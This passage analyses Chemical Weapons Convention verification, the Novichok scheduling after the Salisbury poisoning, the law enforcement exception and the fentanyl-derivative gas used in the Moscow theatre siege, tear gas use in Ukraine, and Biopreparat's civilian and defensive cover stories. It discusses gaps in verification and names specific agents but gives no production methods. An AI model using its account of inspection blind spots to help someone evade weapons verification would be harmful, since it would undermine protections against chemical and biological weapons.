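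### Declarations and inspections

At least 180 days before a new production site opens, the state must give the OPCW the site's location and a detailed technical description. It must also agree with the OPCW on how inspections there will work. After that, it files two declarations a year. The first, due at least 90 days before the year begins, covers what the site plans to make and why. The second, due within 90 days after the year ends, covers what the site made, used, shipped and stored.

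Inspectors can check a laboratory's stock against these figures. Suppose a protective laboratory ended last year with 200 grams of an agent. This year it reports making 300 grams, using 250 in filter tests and sending 50 to another site, so it should have 200 grams left. If inspectors find only 120, the laboratory has to explain the missing 80. A false figure for the tests would be harder to detect, because inspectors can't weigh agent that has been used up. They can ask how many filters the laboratory tested, but they then have to judge whether 250 grams is a plausible amount.

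Part VI does require that judgement at the smaller declared sites, where inspectors must verify that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted the chemical to another use. At the single small-scale facility, the stated aim is narrower, to verify that the state has declared its production correctly and, in particular, that the total does not exceed one tonne. The state must still be able to justify whatever it makes there.

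At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states, so at least 20 of those states had only one. The total includes research and medical sites as well as protective ones, so the number of protective sites may be lower. OPCW inspectors visited 11 of the 28 facilities that year. At that rate they would visit each one about every two and a half years, far more often than they visit most of the chemical industry. In the same year, they inspected 18 per cent of the eligible Schedule 2 sites and 3 per cent of the Schedule 3 sites. They also spent more time at Schedule 1 sites, averaging 21 inspector-days per visit, compared with about eight at an ordinary chemical plant.

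The OPCW's summary of the year does not give separate results for the Schedule 1 visits. Across all 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections they recommended that the state add information to its declarations. They took and analysed samples on only six visits. The system therefore seems good at finding paperwork errors, but its clean record on more serious matters is reassuring only about the sites that states have chosen to declare.

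States mostly file their Schedule 1 declarations, though some are late. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 states met the October 2025 deadline for declaring their 2026 plans. The other three, Belgium, Finland and Serbia, filed within about five weeks of the deadline, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

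### Reporting on national protective programmes

Besides making Schedule 1 chemicals, a defence programme may buy masks, train hospital staff or develop antidotes using harmless substitutes. Article X therefore requires every member to report to the OPCW each year on its national programme for protection against chemical weapons. On 4 April 2025, for example, Britain reported on its 2024 programme.

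Many members do not fulfil this duty. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 69 states that reported during 2025, just over a third of the 193 members, and 17 of those states declared that they had no programme or protective measures. Since 1997, 165 members have reported at least once. BWC members reported at a higher rate in their best year for confidence-building measures, even though only the Article X report is a legal obligation.

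Six of the 24 states with Schedule 1 plans for 2026 are missing from the list of those that reported on their protective programmes in 2025: Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea. This is probably carelessness in most cases, since all six submitted the more detailed declarations about their facilities. But the OPCW received figures for particular sites without a current account of the programmes they might belong to. Inspectors check the facility declarations, but the treaty does not provide for inspections to verify the Article X reports on protective programmes.

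### One tonne and 72,304 tonnes

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, an average of about 9,000 tonnes each, and the OPCW verified in July 2023 that the last of them had been destroyed. If all 193 members held the full tonne that Part VI allows each of them, their combined 193 tonnes would equal about 0.27 per cent of the declared stockpiles. The 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities could hold at most 24 tonnes between them.

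Protective work seems to need far less than the limit of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals per state. The possessor states could withdraw these chemicals from their stockpiles for permitted purposes before destroying the rest, and the OPCW records that they withdrew only 2.913 tonnes in 26 years. This figure does not cover all protective work, because laboratories also made fresh material.

Weight is a crude way to compare these stocks, because a tonne of nerve agent is far more deadly than a tonne of chlorine. One tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people in a crowded city. But an army fighting with it would have to contaminate large areas repeatedly and keep stocks with many units. Syria, whose programme was small by Soviet or American standards, declared more than 1,300 tonnes. Under the Part VI limits, a state cannot lawfully build up that kind of arsenal by saving a little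 each year. Holding more than a tonne is unlawful whatever the reason, so an inspector who finds five tonnes doesn't need to work out what the government intended.

The 72,304 tonnes include only what states declared. OPCW inspectors could never confirm that the former Syrian government had declared everything. That government amended its first declaration 20 times, eventually adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, and work on six more chemical warfare agents. The Part VI limits applied to Syria throughout, but inspectors could not measure stocks at places they did not know about.

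Full compliance with the convention's one-tonne limit would not prevent killings with nerve agent. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway needed only a few litres, and an assassin needs a tiny fraction of that. A state that diverted a few grams from a lawful protective programme would gravely violate the convention, but the loss would be very hard to notice in a stock of several kilograms.

The limits also do not cover expertise. Members had to destroy or convert their weapons factories, but nothing in Part VI restricts how many chemists a state employs or what records they keep. A protective laboratory that makes a few hundred grams each year also keeps its staff in practice. This is hard to avoid, because a country cannot test its defences against a nerve agent unless somebody knows how to make and handle one. A government that later decided to rearm would have to build a factory, but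 it would already have people to advise the builders.

### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok family of nerve agents in secret during the last decades of the Cold War. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, disclosed the programme in the Russian press in 1992, a few months before the CWC opened for signature. The negotiators did not put the agents on any of the convention's schedules.

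On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury after being poisoned with a Novichok. Both survived, but in July a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after coming into contact with the agent in a perfume bottle. The OPCW confirmed British scientists' identification of the chemical. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies involvement.

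The attack was illegal under the CWC even though Novichoks were not on the schedules, because the general purpose criterion applies to any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Article III also required members to declare all their chemical weapons and any laboratories and test sites they had used since 1946 mainly to develop such weapons. These duties applied to both listed and unlisted chemicals from the day the treaty came into force.

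Routine inspectors, however, had no reason to look for Novichoks. Part VI applies only to Schedule 1 chemicals, so its one-tonne limit, restrictions on where a state could produce and annual declarations did not cover these agents until 2020. A defence laboratory could lawfully make a small amount for research into antidotes without telling the OPCW, as long as the amount fitted the purpose. In September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. This was accurate for what Russia had declared, but it could not show whether Russia had kept anything else.

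Protective work also complicated the argument about who was responsible. Russian officials suggested that the poison might have come from Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, a few miles from Salisbury. There is no good evidence for this, but they could suggest it because defence laboratories do handle such agents. The more states that lawfully hold samples for protection, the less investigators can establish about the culprit from chemical analysis alone.

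Canada, the Netherlands and the United States then proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia made separate proposals. Members approved changes from both sets on 27 November 2019. These were the first amendments to the schedules, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), and they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

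The new rules did not require states to account for their earlier lawful work. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) recognised that some undeclared sites might already be working with the new chemicals, and gave states until 2 October 2020 to declare any where they meant to continue. Declarations of past activity only had to cover the period from 7 June, so a state that finished a protective project with Novichoks on 6 June had nothing to report about it under these rules. The duty to declare chemical weapons was separate and had always applied.

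Adding the Novichok agents to the schedules was still worthwhile. A protective laboratory that makes one must now declare it, and if inspectors find that a declared site has made one secretly, they can report a violation without having to prove why the site made it. But the schedules are public, so a new entry also draws attention to chemicals that a would-be poisoner might not have considered.

The benefit depends on states declaring their sites. Russia told the OPCW in 2025 that it had protective measures or a protective programme, but it is not among the 24 states that declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. Germany is in the same position, so a missing declaration is not evidence of cheating. But inspectors have no declared Schedule 1 facility to visit in either country. Another member that suspected a hidden facility could demand a challenge inspection, but no state had done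 so by the time of OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

The amendment also did not cover poisons outside the families it listed. Epibatidine, the toxin in the Navalny case, now has much the same status that Novichoks had in 2018, so a laboratory that holds a small amount for research does not have to declare it.

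## The law enforcement exception and toxic chemicals used by police and troops

The law enforcement exception in the CWC lets a government use toxic chemicals on people, usually against their will, whereas protective laboratories use them on filters, detectors and animals. Police forces around the world rely on this exception when they fire tear gas. But the treaty does not define law enforcement or list the chemicals that police may use for it, and the tear gas used to disperse rioters can also be used in combat to force soldiers out of trenches.

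### The wording of the exception

The exception depends on two provisions in Article II, which the OPCW publishes, and one in Article I, which the US Department of State reprints in *General Obligations*.

| Provision | Effect | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Article II(9)(d) | Permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" | "Law enforcement" |
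| Article II(7) | Defines a riot control agent as a chemical on none of the schedules that rapidly causes irritation or disabling physical effects, which "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends | How short the time must be |
| Article I(5) | Bans the use of riot control agents "as a method of warfare" | "Method of warfare" |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to fire a reasonable amount of CS, a common tear gas, into a riot at home (Article II(9)(d)), but prohibits soldiers from firing it into an enemy trench (Article I(5)). States have disagreed about the cases in between, and about whether police may use drugs much stronger than tear gas.

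Meselson and Perry Robinson (1994), in *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, traced the exception's vague wording to a rushed compromise before the negotiators' deadline in August 1992. The chairman's original draft had referred to "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". Some governments, well short of a majority, wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals beyond customary police use. Others wanted to rule out anything like the American use of CS in the Vietnam War. One state, which the editorial does not name, executed prisoners with toxic chemicals and needed the treaty to allow it. In the final text, "domestic" applies only to riot control.

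### Which chemicals may police use?

On a broad reading of the exception, police may use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1. The word "including" supports this reading because it suggests that riot control is only one part of law enforcement. The treaty's Verification Annex also supports it by barring Schedule 1 chemicals from law enforcement. That rule would be redundant if police could use only riot control agents, because Article II(7) already excludes every scheduled chemical from that group.

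Harvard law professor Abram Chayes, Meselson and Justin Smith argued for a narrow reading of the law enforcement exception in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They relied on the general purpose criterion, under which the type of chemical must fit the purpose. In their view, police may use a chemical for its toxic effects only if it meets the definition of a riot control agent. The one exemption they allowed was for executions, in which a state could use any chemical outside Schedule 1. This exemption is awkward for their case because it concedes that law enforcement covers some toxic chemicals other than riot control agents.

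The narrow reading still suits the treaty's aims better. Meselson and Perry Robinson warned that under the broad reading, a government could develop a new disabling drug, load it into weapons and stockpile them, as long as it said they were for law enforcement.

A state that acts on the broad reading of the law enforcement exception could also keep a powerful anaesthetic secret. Under Article III(1)(e), as Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* (2020) explains, each member must tell the OPCW the name and structure of every chemical it holds for riot control and report any change within 30 days. It does not have to report how much it holds. It does not even have to name chemicals intended for other kinds of law enforcement, so it has to disclose less about the anaesthetic than about ordinary tear gas.

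### Where policing ends

Chayes, Meselson and Smith also proposed a test for the limits of law enforcement, based on existing international rules about where a state may enforce its law. A government may do so on its own territory, but not in another country without that country's consent. Under the proposed test, peacekeepers would need specific authority from the United Nations to use tear gas.

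Under the proposed test, any use of a chemical's toxic effects against enemy fighters, regular or irregular, counts as a method of warfare, even within a state's own territory. A government fighting a civil war therefore could not justify gassing rebels as law enforcement by calling them criminals. The test would rule out tear gas against rebel positions, though using it on a rioting crowd in a rebel town could still be lawful.

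OPCW members have not settled the scope of law enforcement, and Crowley (2016), in *Perilous Paths*, found that none of the organisation's policymaking bodies had addressed it. He also noted allegations that American forces had used riot control agents to clear caves in Afghanistan and that Turkish forces had used them against Kurdish fighters. No member had publicly challenged either country about these allegations at the OPCW.

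The United States has its own rules. President Gerald Ford signed Executive Order 11850 on 8 April 1975, two days before the country ratified the Geneva Protocol. The order, reprinted in the US Code's *War and National Defense*, commits the United States not to be the first to use tear gas and similar agents in a war, but leaves room for "defensive military modes to save lives". Ford gave four examples:

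- controlling riots in areas under direct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war
- reducing civilian casualties when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protecting convoys behind the front from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

The armed forces need the president's approval in advance for any such use.

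Riot control in a prison camp is close to ordinary policing because the army already has custody of the prisoners. The rescue example is much harder to reconcile with the CWC. A helicopter crew that drops tear gas on enemy soldiers closing in on a downed pilot is using the gas against combatants in war. The crew's purpose is defensive, but Article I(5) contains no exception for defensive uses.

When the Senate consented to the CWC in April 1997, it required the president to certify that the treaty did not restrict American use of riot control agents, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping operations or in peacetime operations near other countries' wars. It also barred him from changing Ford's order. Article XXII of the CWC prohibits reservations to the treaty's main text. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020) calls the American position "tenuous".

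American officials have maintained that riot control agents are not chemical weapons. Stephen Ledogar, who represented the United States in the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, told the Senate in 1994 that this was why the treaty defined them separately. Joseph Benkert, a Pentagon official, repeated the position in 2006. Chayes, Meselson and Smith had already objected that the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical includes anything that causes "temporary incapacitation", as tear gas does. They added that if the officials were right, a state could stockpile howitzer shells filled with tear gas and break the treaty only when it fired them. They still thought nearly every use the United States then intended was lawful.

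Four months after the CWC came into force, American helicopters serving with NATO in Bosnia dropped tear gas on a crowd in Brcko, where clashes had forced international police to leave. A few days later, another American unit used tear gas against about 250 people armed with sticks and stones. Because these were riots, a supporter of the broad reading could call the responses law enforcement, but they were not domestic. Arms Control Law found no later incident, though it did not discuss the allegation about Afghan caves.

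### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists took over 900 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. They wired the building with explosives, placed 18 suicide bombers among the hostages and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Early on 26 October, the security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. They stormed the building a few minutes later and shot most of the bombers while they were unconscious, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011).

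More than 730 hostages got out alive. By the end of the year, investigators had counted 129 dead hostages and attributed 125 of the deaths to causes other than bullets. About one hostage in seven therefore died after breathing the gas.

Survivors and relatives told the court that nobody had informed the doctors about the gas, that hospitals were short of naloxone, which counteracts opioid drugs, and that some victims suffocated because rescuers had laid them on their backs. The government disputed this account and said the medics had the information and supplies they needed.

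Four days after the rescue, the Russian health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, confirmed that the gas contained derivatives of fentanyl, a strong opioid anaesthetic. The security forces did not reveal the exact formula, even to Russian courts. A decade later, British scientists identified the drugs from the clothing of two British survivors and the urine of a third survivor. According to *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012), the aerosol was a mixture of carfentanil and remifentanil. The scientists could not determine the proportions, and they attributed the deaths to the combination of the aerosol and poor medical care.

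Russian officials argued that the CWC did not prohibit the compounds because they were not lethal, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. This argument was poor even apart from the deaths, because the treaty also covers chemicals that only incapacitate. Russia had a better argument under the law enforcement exception, since its own security forces were acting in its own capital against people who had committed a serious crime, and neither drug is on Schedule 1. Those facts could be enough to make the operation lawful on the broad reading of the exception, but it was unlawful on the narrow reading because these anaesthetics act on the brain and can continue to endanger people after they leave the gas.

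No body with authority over the CWC decided between these readings. The European Court of Human Rights considered the siege under a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. RFE/RL's *European Court Finds Russia Botched Theater-Siege Rescue* reported that the court found Russia was right to use force, including gas, to end the siege, but had taken too little care in evacuating and treating the hostages. The court also faulted the investigation afterwards. Its acceptance of the gas does not settle whether the gas was a chemical weapon.

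The Russian government had a serious case for using such a drug. Its explosives experts had considered three scenarios, all involving loss of life, and a later examination of the bombs indicated that they would probably have killed most people in the hall. But the government told the court that the dose was based on what an "average person" could withstand, although the hostages included children and people weakened by three days of captivity. A doctor giving an anaesthetic can adjust the dose for each patient and watch their breathing, but nobody could do this for hundreds of people in a theatre. The British Medical Association, which Crowley quotes, concluded that a drug able to incapacitate people "without risk of death in a tactical situation does not exist".

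### The 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs

Australia and Switzerland led efforts at the OPCW to restrict such drugs, and in December 2015 Australia submitted a paper with 21 co-sponsors. On 1 December 2021, the annual conference of CWC members adopted a decision on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, for which the OPCW listed 52 co-sponsors.

In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), members decided that using these chemicals as an aerosol "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". They relied on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had warned that the gap between an effective dose and a dangerous one can be very small, because an aerosol spreads unevenly and people react to it differently. The advisers had also concluded that these chemicals do not meet the definition of a riot control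 agent. Members added that munitions designed to do harm by releasing them would be chemical weapons.

The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Russia and China voted no. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, told TASS that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He added that about 10,000 substances act on the central nervous system and that many of them are used in farming and medicine.

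The decision includes no list of chemicals, as Shulgin said, but it does not restrict farmers or doctors. It concerns only law enforcement, and members expressly left other permitted purposes unaffected. A list would also have left out any drug not yet invented.

Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador in Washington, complained in a statement reported by TASS that the United States was "pushing through" its approach. The complaint has some merit, because the 85 states that voted in favour were fewer than half of the CWC's members, and they adopted an understanding of the existing text without amending it. States that voted against it will probably keep disputing that the treaty ever meant this.

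According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the US State Department said the decision showed that countries could not develop an offensive capability "under the guise of doing so for law enforcement". The American government's *Condition 10(C) Report* describes the decision as partly a direct response to fears that Russia and Iran were pursuing these drugs for offensive purposes. The concern is reasonable even without evidence about any particular country, because scientists who develop an aerosol for hostage rescues have to learn how to spread a drug through the air at an effective dose, and an army could use what they learn.

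The decision would cover a repeat of the Moscow operation, but it deals only with aerosols, so it does not address a drug that police deliver by dart or injection. Crowley had reported in 2016 that China possessed weapons for incapacitating individuals with chemicals, and that Israel had reportedly used one. The decision also does not cover chemicals that disable people without acting on the central nervous system, or settle whether police may use anything besides riot control agents. It created no new declarations or inspections. Members based it on "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and asked the scientific advisers to keep the subject under review, so a government that claimed to have found a safer drug could ask members to reconsider.

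### Tear gas on protesters

Even ordinary tear gas is lawful only within limits. In a passage that Arms Control Law quotes, Krutzsch and other legal commentators argue that it can become a chemical weapon if police use it on people who cannot escape before the effects become serious or irreversible. Firing a canister into a locked cell could therefore break the CWC, even though firing one in a street might not. Crowley cites a study that found human rights violations involving riot control agents in at least 95 countries or territories between 2009 and 2013. CWC members had not publicly raised any of these cases at the OPCW.

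In December 2025 the BBC reported evidence that riot police in Georgia had added camite, an irritant used in the First World War, to the water cannon used against anti-government protesters in Tbilisi in late 2024. Protesters described symptoms that lasted for weeks. The Georgian authorities called the findings absurd and said the police had acted lawfully.

Police action against a demonstration in the capital is law enforcement under any interpretation, so the legal question is whether the chemical was of a permitted type. If its normal effects last for weeks, it does not meet the definition of a riot control agent. But the symptoms are weak evidence of which chemical the police used, because a heavy dose of ordinary tear gas can also cause lasting harm. A sample from a water cannon's tank would be much better evidence. Georgia's declaration to the OPCW would also be relevant, since it should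 name every chemical the country holds for riot control.

### From police use to the battlefield

Just before the First World War, French police considered using irritant gases to drive armed bandits out of barricaded buildings without a gunfight. French soldiers took tear gas grenades to the front in 1914. After the war, former members of the US Chemical Warfare Service promoted tear gas to American police forces. Arms Control Law describes this as a way to defeat ratification of the Geneva Protocol and so preserve the option of chemical warfare. It was harder to argue that soldiers should never have tear gas if police used it regularly at home.

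The CWC leaves this source of supply in place. A government that wanted to use mustard gas would first have to make it secretly, because members must destroy their stocks and factories. Tear gas is already in production, and police or troops know how to use it, so a commander who wants it at the front can simply order it sent there by lorry. The gas becomes illegal when someone decides to use it in battle, and by then inspectors can do little to prevent its use.

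The rule on types offers some earlier protection, because some weapons have no use in policing. In 2010, campaigners found a Turkish state company promoting a 120 mm mortar round filled with CS, with a range of about eight kilometres. Turkey accepted that such rounds were prohibited and reported that it had destroyed its remaining stock. Crowley also lists Russian designs for tear gas mortar shells and for 500-kilogram cluster bombs, last advertised publicly in 2009, and argues that members should treat such munitions as chemical weapons.

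The rule is much less useful for a hand grenade, which may suit a riot squad and an infantry unit equally well. Drones have further narrowed the difference between police and military equipment. In 2015 a South African company announced a riot control drone that could drop up to 48 tear gas grenades on a crowd, and a drone equipped this way could also drop them on a trench.

### Tear gas in the war in Ukraine

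Ukraine accuses Russian forces of routinely using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals, and by November 2026 it claimed to have documented more than 14,000 such attacks since 2022. Ukrainian troops needed medical care in 3,000 of them, according to *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026). Ukraine alleges that Russian units use the gas to force soldiers out of trenches and buildings and then attack them. CS rarely kills in the open, but soldiers fleeing it may well die if they run into gunfire.

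Britain and the United States have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. It is on Schedule 3, so it cannot qualify as a riot control agent under Article II(7).

OPCW laboratories have repeatedly found the tear gas CS in material from the front in Ukraine. The organisation reported it in three samples in November 2024. *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Found Banned CS Agent in Ukraine-Supplied Samples* (The Moscow Times, 2025) describes a second report, which found CS in nine samples taken from grenade shells, soil and plants after three alleged attacks in October 2024. *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples* (The Sun, 2025) describes a third, from June 2025, which covered seven samples, including the remains of a drone. None of the three reports blamed either side. The results are good evidence that somebody used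 tear gas on the battlefield, but a laboratory cannot tell from CS on a grenade shell which army used it.

Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using banned substances. It has disputed the facts rather than relied on the law enforcement exception, which would hardly cover attacks on soldiers in trenches.

In November 2026 Ukraine circulated an investigation that assigned responsibility for an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Two OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed CS in the samples, and the investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping the grenade used in the attack. The OPCW gave expert support and, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, confirmed that the procedures met its standards. This makes the findings more credible than an ordinary wartime accusation, although Ukraine, which led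 the investigation, is one of the combatants.

Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia on 25 November to halt its alleged use of toxic chemicals, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. They also wanted the perpetrators identified through OPCW procedures.

UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that Ukraine's investigators also concluded that a Russian state arms manufacturer mass-produces such grenades and sends them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front. On this account, the army had its own stock and did not have to borrow from the police. The exception may still have made that stock easier to keep. Before the invasion, an inspector who found tear gas grenades in the arsenal would have had to ask what they were for, and Russia could have answered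 that soldiers sometimes have to control riots.

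## How Biopreparat concealed weapons work as civilian and defensive research

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and signed it in April 1972. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to enlarge and modernise the biological weapons programme the country had run since 1928. They gave much of the work to Biopreparat, a new and officially civilian organisation. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, estimates that by the late 1980s the Soviet programme was probably more than ten times as large as the American one had been before 1969.

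Biopreparat's staff usually told people nothing about their work. When they did describe it, they said they were making pesticides or working on defence. The defence claim makes Biopreparat an obvious example for anyone who thinks the protective exception is a loophole, but it was only part of the concealment.

### The decision to build a new programme

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) dates the decision to sometime between 1969 and 1971. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and Moscow opposed the idea until 1971. Zilinskas traces the new programme mainly to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov.

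The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Khrushchev to suppress genetics, which left Soviet biology in a poor state. Even after Lysenko's fall in 1964, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand the molecular biology that Western scientists were developing, but Ovchinnikov did. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and was soon one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. He seems to have concluded that the quickest way to get money for the new biology was to promise the army something. He supposedly complained that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, adding, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal.

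In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defence required the use of modern biotechnology to develop biological weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. He had never read the memorandum, but friends at the Academy had told him roughly what was in it. In 2013 slides published by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg names Ovchinnikov as one of four authors. He calls their motive "parochial", because they were competing for research money.

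Ovchinnikov could not order a weapons programme himself. The Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev left most military questions to the Ministry of Defence, and in practice to its General Staff, where Smirnov had run biological warfare since the 1950s. Some officials in the ministry thought Smirnov's programme was achieving little and that the growing nuclear arsenal made it unnecessary. Ovchinnikov's genetics gave Smirnov an argument against them. The General Staff created the 15th Directorate to run the expanded programme, and Smirnov led it until 1985. The ministry was still unenthusiastic, according to Leitenberg, and every agent it stockpiled came from the older programme.

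Much of this account is reconstructed, because the decision papers are still secret and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists and dozens of other people for their 2012 history. Even senior Biopreparat staff lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions, so they could only repeat what military colleagues had let slip. Historians know more about the programme's last years. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) announced the publication of internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep the programme hidden. Nobody has published similar papers about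 its beginning.

The best-known inside account is Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999). Ken Alibek was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 until he left for the United States in 1992. He dates the founding decree to 1973, while Zilinskas describes a top secret edict of 1971, and there may have been more than one decree. Alibek recalls a 1988 meeting about putting germs on SS-18 missiles, an idea he says nobody had considered before. Leitenberg objects that Alibek never mentioned such a weapon in his debriefings, and that work on one had begun in the 1970s and stalled. Alibek is probably more reliable on how Biopreparat recruited and briefed him, which he experienced himself, than on grand strategy.

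### Why Moscow doubted the American renunciation

President Nixon's announcement in November 1969 should have made Smirnov's case harder. The Americans destroyed their weapons in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 they also showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, around former weapons laboratories being converted for cancer research. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of his visit. His complaint was reasonable, because a building that still looked like a weapons laboratory was poor evidence that the Americans had stopped. But the visit came too late to explain the Soviet decision.

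A story circulated in Moscow that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Few Soviet officials had the information to dispute this. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known the story was false, but Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help the General Staff get money for its projects. Soviet officers may also have misread what Americans published. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article by a doctor about weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet journal was unlikely to have printed such an article without official approval, so a reader in Moscow could have mistaken the doctor's speculation for American policy.

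American agencies also encouraged the suspicion by secretly feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American biological weapons from about 1965 to mid-1971. After Nixon's announcement, this included the claim that a covert offensive programme continued. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as suggesting that the false stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The evidence for this is weak, because Leitenberg notes that the available Politburo documents do not mention the American deception and that none of the people he and Zilinskas interviewed had heard of it.

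Soviet leaders may also have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead, which Leitenberg lists among the likely motives. In testimony that the U.S. House of Representatives published as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), he points out that Moscow had been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, and that all of the accusations were fabricated. The Soviet government could likewise have invented an American programme to motivate its own scientists. Different people in Moscow probably believed different things, and nobody can say which belief decided the matter until the archives open.

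### Soldiers, civilians and standby factories

The 15th Directorate controlled both a military and a nominally civilian organisation. The Ministry of Defence had its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad), and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Outsiders still know little about what these institutes achieved.

Biopreparat's main sites included an institute for bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and one for viruses, later known as Vector, near Novosibirsk in Siberia. It had two more large institutes, a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and about 40 other facilities. Some of these were "mobilisation" plants, which the government kept ready to make biological weapons in a war but which could make other products in peacetime. The plant at Omutninsk, for example, had been producing pesticides since the 1960s.

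Alibek writes that more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons at the programme's peak in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. The Russian archives that might confirm these figures are closed. Alibek was well placed to know about Biopreparat, but less so about the military institutes and other ministries. He also counted everyone in research, testing, production and equipment design, many of whom did not know what their work was for, so his figures measure the size of the organisation rather than the number of people who knowingly worked on weapons.

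Three programmes matter most for understanding the concealment.

| Programme | Purpose | Who did much of the work | Status under Article I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferment | Weapons against people | Biopreparat and the military institutes | Unlawful |
| Ekology | Weapons against livestock and crops | Ministry of Agriculture | Unlawful |
| Problem 5 | Defence against biological attack and dangerous foreign diseases | Ministry of Health, especially its anti-plague institutes | Lawful, as long as the work was defensive |

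Problem 5 was named after the fifth in a series of health commissions. The first four dealt with plague, cholera and methods of diagnosis. The institutes that did most of the work belonged to the anti-plague system, a national network responsible for protecting the country from dangerous diseases. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who ran two of these institutes before moving to Biopreparat in the early 1970s, dated Problem 5 to the 1950s, but another of Zilinskas's sources said the 1970s.

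Problem 5 produced much defensive work. Its scientists tested antibiotics from around the world and tried to improve the plague vaccine. The anti-plague system also trained mobile teams of about 20 people who could set up a laboratory within hours of a suspicious outbreak. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, Problem 5 institutes prepared tests and treatments for exotic diseases that foreign visitors might bring.

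The same institutes also helped the weapons programme, often without their scientists knowing it. The institutes had orders to report especially dangerous germs that they found in the field to Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defence. They also supplied samples and research results, and trained military scientists to handle the organisms safely. Reports to the ministry on research meant to protect people from plague could save the weapons designers a great deal of work.

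### Cover stories for outsiders and staff

Soviet officials prepared a cover story, which they called a "legend", for every secret activity. Biopreparat institutes had two. One was that an institute's work was civilian, for people who knew nothing about it, and the other was that the work was defensive, for people who knew too much to believe the first.

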